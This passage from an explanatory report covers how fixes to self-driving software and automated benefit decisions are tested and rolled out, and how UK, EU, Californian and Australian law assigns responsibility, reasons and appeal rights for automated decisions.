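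Developers then retrain the model on school buses, with a target score of 1. Both features are present in every example, so training raises both numbers by the same amount, to 0.65 and 0.35. The school bus now scores 1 and the car waits. But an ordinary city bus at a stop, with no flashing lights, scores 0.65, so the car waits behind it too. Adding city buses to the training data would help, but developers would have to foresee the need for them. Real models have millions or billions of such numbers, so developers have to repeat all their tests after retraining, including those that seem unrelated to the fault.

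With either approach, a mistake in an update can reach every vehicle. Waymo's recall over construction zones covered nearly 4,000 cars (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

Developers can limit the damage from a faulty update by installing it on a few vehicles first, but the fault may not appear in such a small group. Suppose it appears about once in every 1,000 days of driving per car. If 40 cars are driven daily for a week, there is about a 24% chance that it appears at least once. In the full fleet of 4,000, it would appear about four times a day.

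Updating benefits software corrects only future decisions. The agency still has to find and reopen the old ones, so it needs a record of which version it used for each case.

### Who answers for a self-driving car

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility for the driving from the person in the driving seat to the company that puts the vehicle forward for authorisation, which may be its manufacturer or a software developer. A regulator can fine that company or order it to correct a fault. The Highway Code has stated since 2022 that people are not responsible for how a self-driving vehicle drives itself in a valid situation.

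Before a vehicle can be authorised, it must pass a test of whether it can travel autonomously "safely and legally". Under the Act, it travels legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. The Act therefore allows for some violations, but it doesn't specify an acceptable rate.

A statement of safety principles, not yet in force in December 2026, will guide the decision. The government published a draft in June, and the consultation closed on 9 September. The law firm CMS counts ten principles in *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (Lightwood, 2026), a minister told Parliament to expect the final version in 2027. The principles may also influence investigations and penalties.

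The draft requires vehicles to be as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and one of the draft's themes is obeying traffic rules. *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from the transport technology association ITS UK, supports the draft as a sensible foundation. In an earlier round, some respondents had called the standard too low. Industry respondents answered that nobody had defined a higher standard that regulators could measure.

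The British government saw no need for a separate principle on explainability, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The International Transport Forum wants automated systems to be able to explain specific decisions, so that a known risk does not recur. Other parts of the British framework could still require such explanations. If none does, an investigator may know that a car ran a stop sign without knowing whether it missed the sign or misread it.

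Asperin (2026), in *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*, reports that California's Assembly Bill 1777 lets police cite the manufacturer when a car has no driver to ticket. Police have been able to issue these citations, called notices of autonomous vehicle noncompliance, since 1 July 2026. The manufacturer must forward each notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which grants the permits that driverless cars need. Unlike a ticket to a human driver, a notice about one robotaxi may be evidence about every car with the same software.

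People injured by an automated car may also sue. Sartor and colleagues explain that negligence depends on human carelessness, while product liability requires a defect that caused the harm. A court may look for a safer alternative design, which is hard for an injured pedestrian to propose without access to the software. The researchers argue for holding automated vehicles to the same duty of care as human drivers. The pedestrian could then rely on what the car did at the junction as evidence.

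Some duties do not concern driving. McLachlan and colleagues ask who must make sure that children wear seat belts in a car with no driver. Legislators could require the car to stop until the belts are fastened, or give the duty to an adult passenger. A developer cannot settle the question by reading the current rule, because its drafters assumed there would be a driver.

### Reasons and appeals in public decisions

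When software decides a benefit claim, the public authority remains responsible for the decision. Guintchev and colleagues describe a principle of European administrative law that requires authorities to give the legal grounds for a decision and the facts behind it, so that people can understand the decision well enough to contest it.

The reasons have to include the step that went wrong. If a letter told Mia only that she owed $5,850, she would not know what to challenge, but if it also said that the agency had assumed she earned $1,000 every fortnight, she could answer with her payslips.

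The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. If such a decision rests on a contract or on consent, Article 22 lets the person demand human intervention and contest the result. Legislation can also authorise automated decisions, as it often does for public benefits, but it must include suitable safeguards, so a claimant's exact rights depend on that legislation. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits more automated decisions than before, but still requires organisations to tell people about significant ones and let them obtain human intervention and contest the result.

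Human review helps only if the reviewer goes back to the law and the facts. An official who reran the averaging program on Mia's annual income would get $5,850 again.

### The courts' final word

A developer's reading of a law, however careful, is a prediction of what a court would decide. Witt and colleagues point out that developers in Australia cannot ask a court to confirm the prediction in advance. The constitution allows federal courts to rule only when somebody's immediate right, duty or liability is at stake. A court may therefore not rule on the developer's reading until a program has applied it to thousands of cases.

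A court decision can also make correct code wrong without changing the statute's text. Developers who track only amendments will miss it, so the links from code to law need to include court decisions as well as statutory sections.
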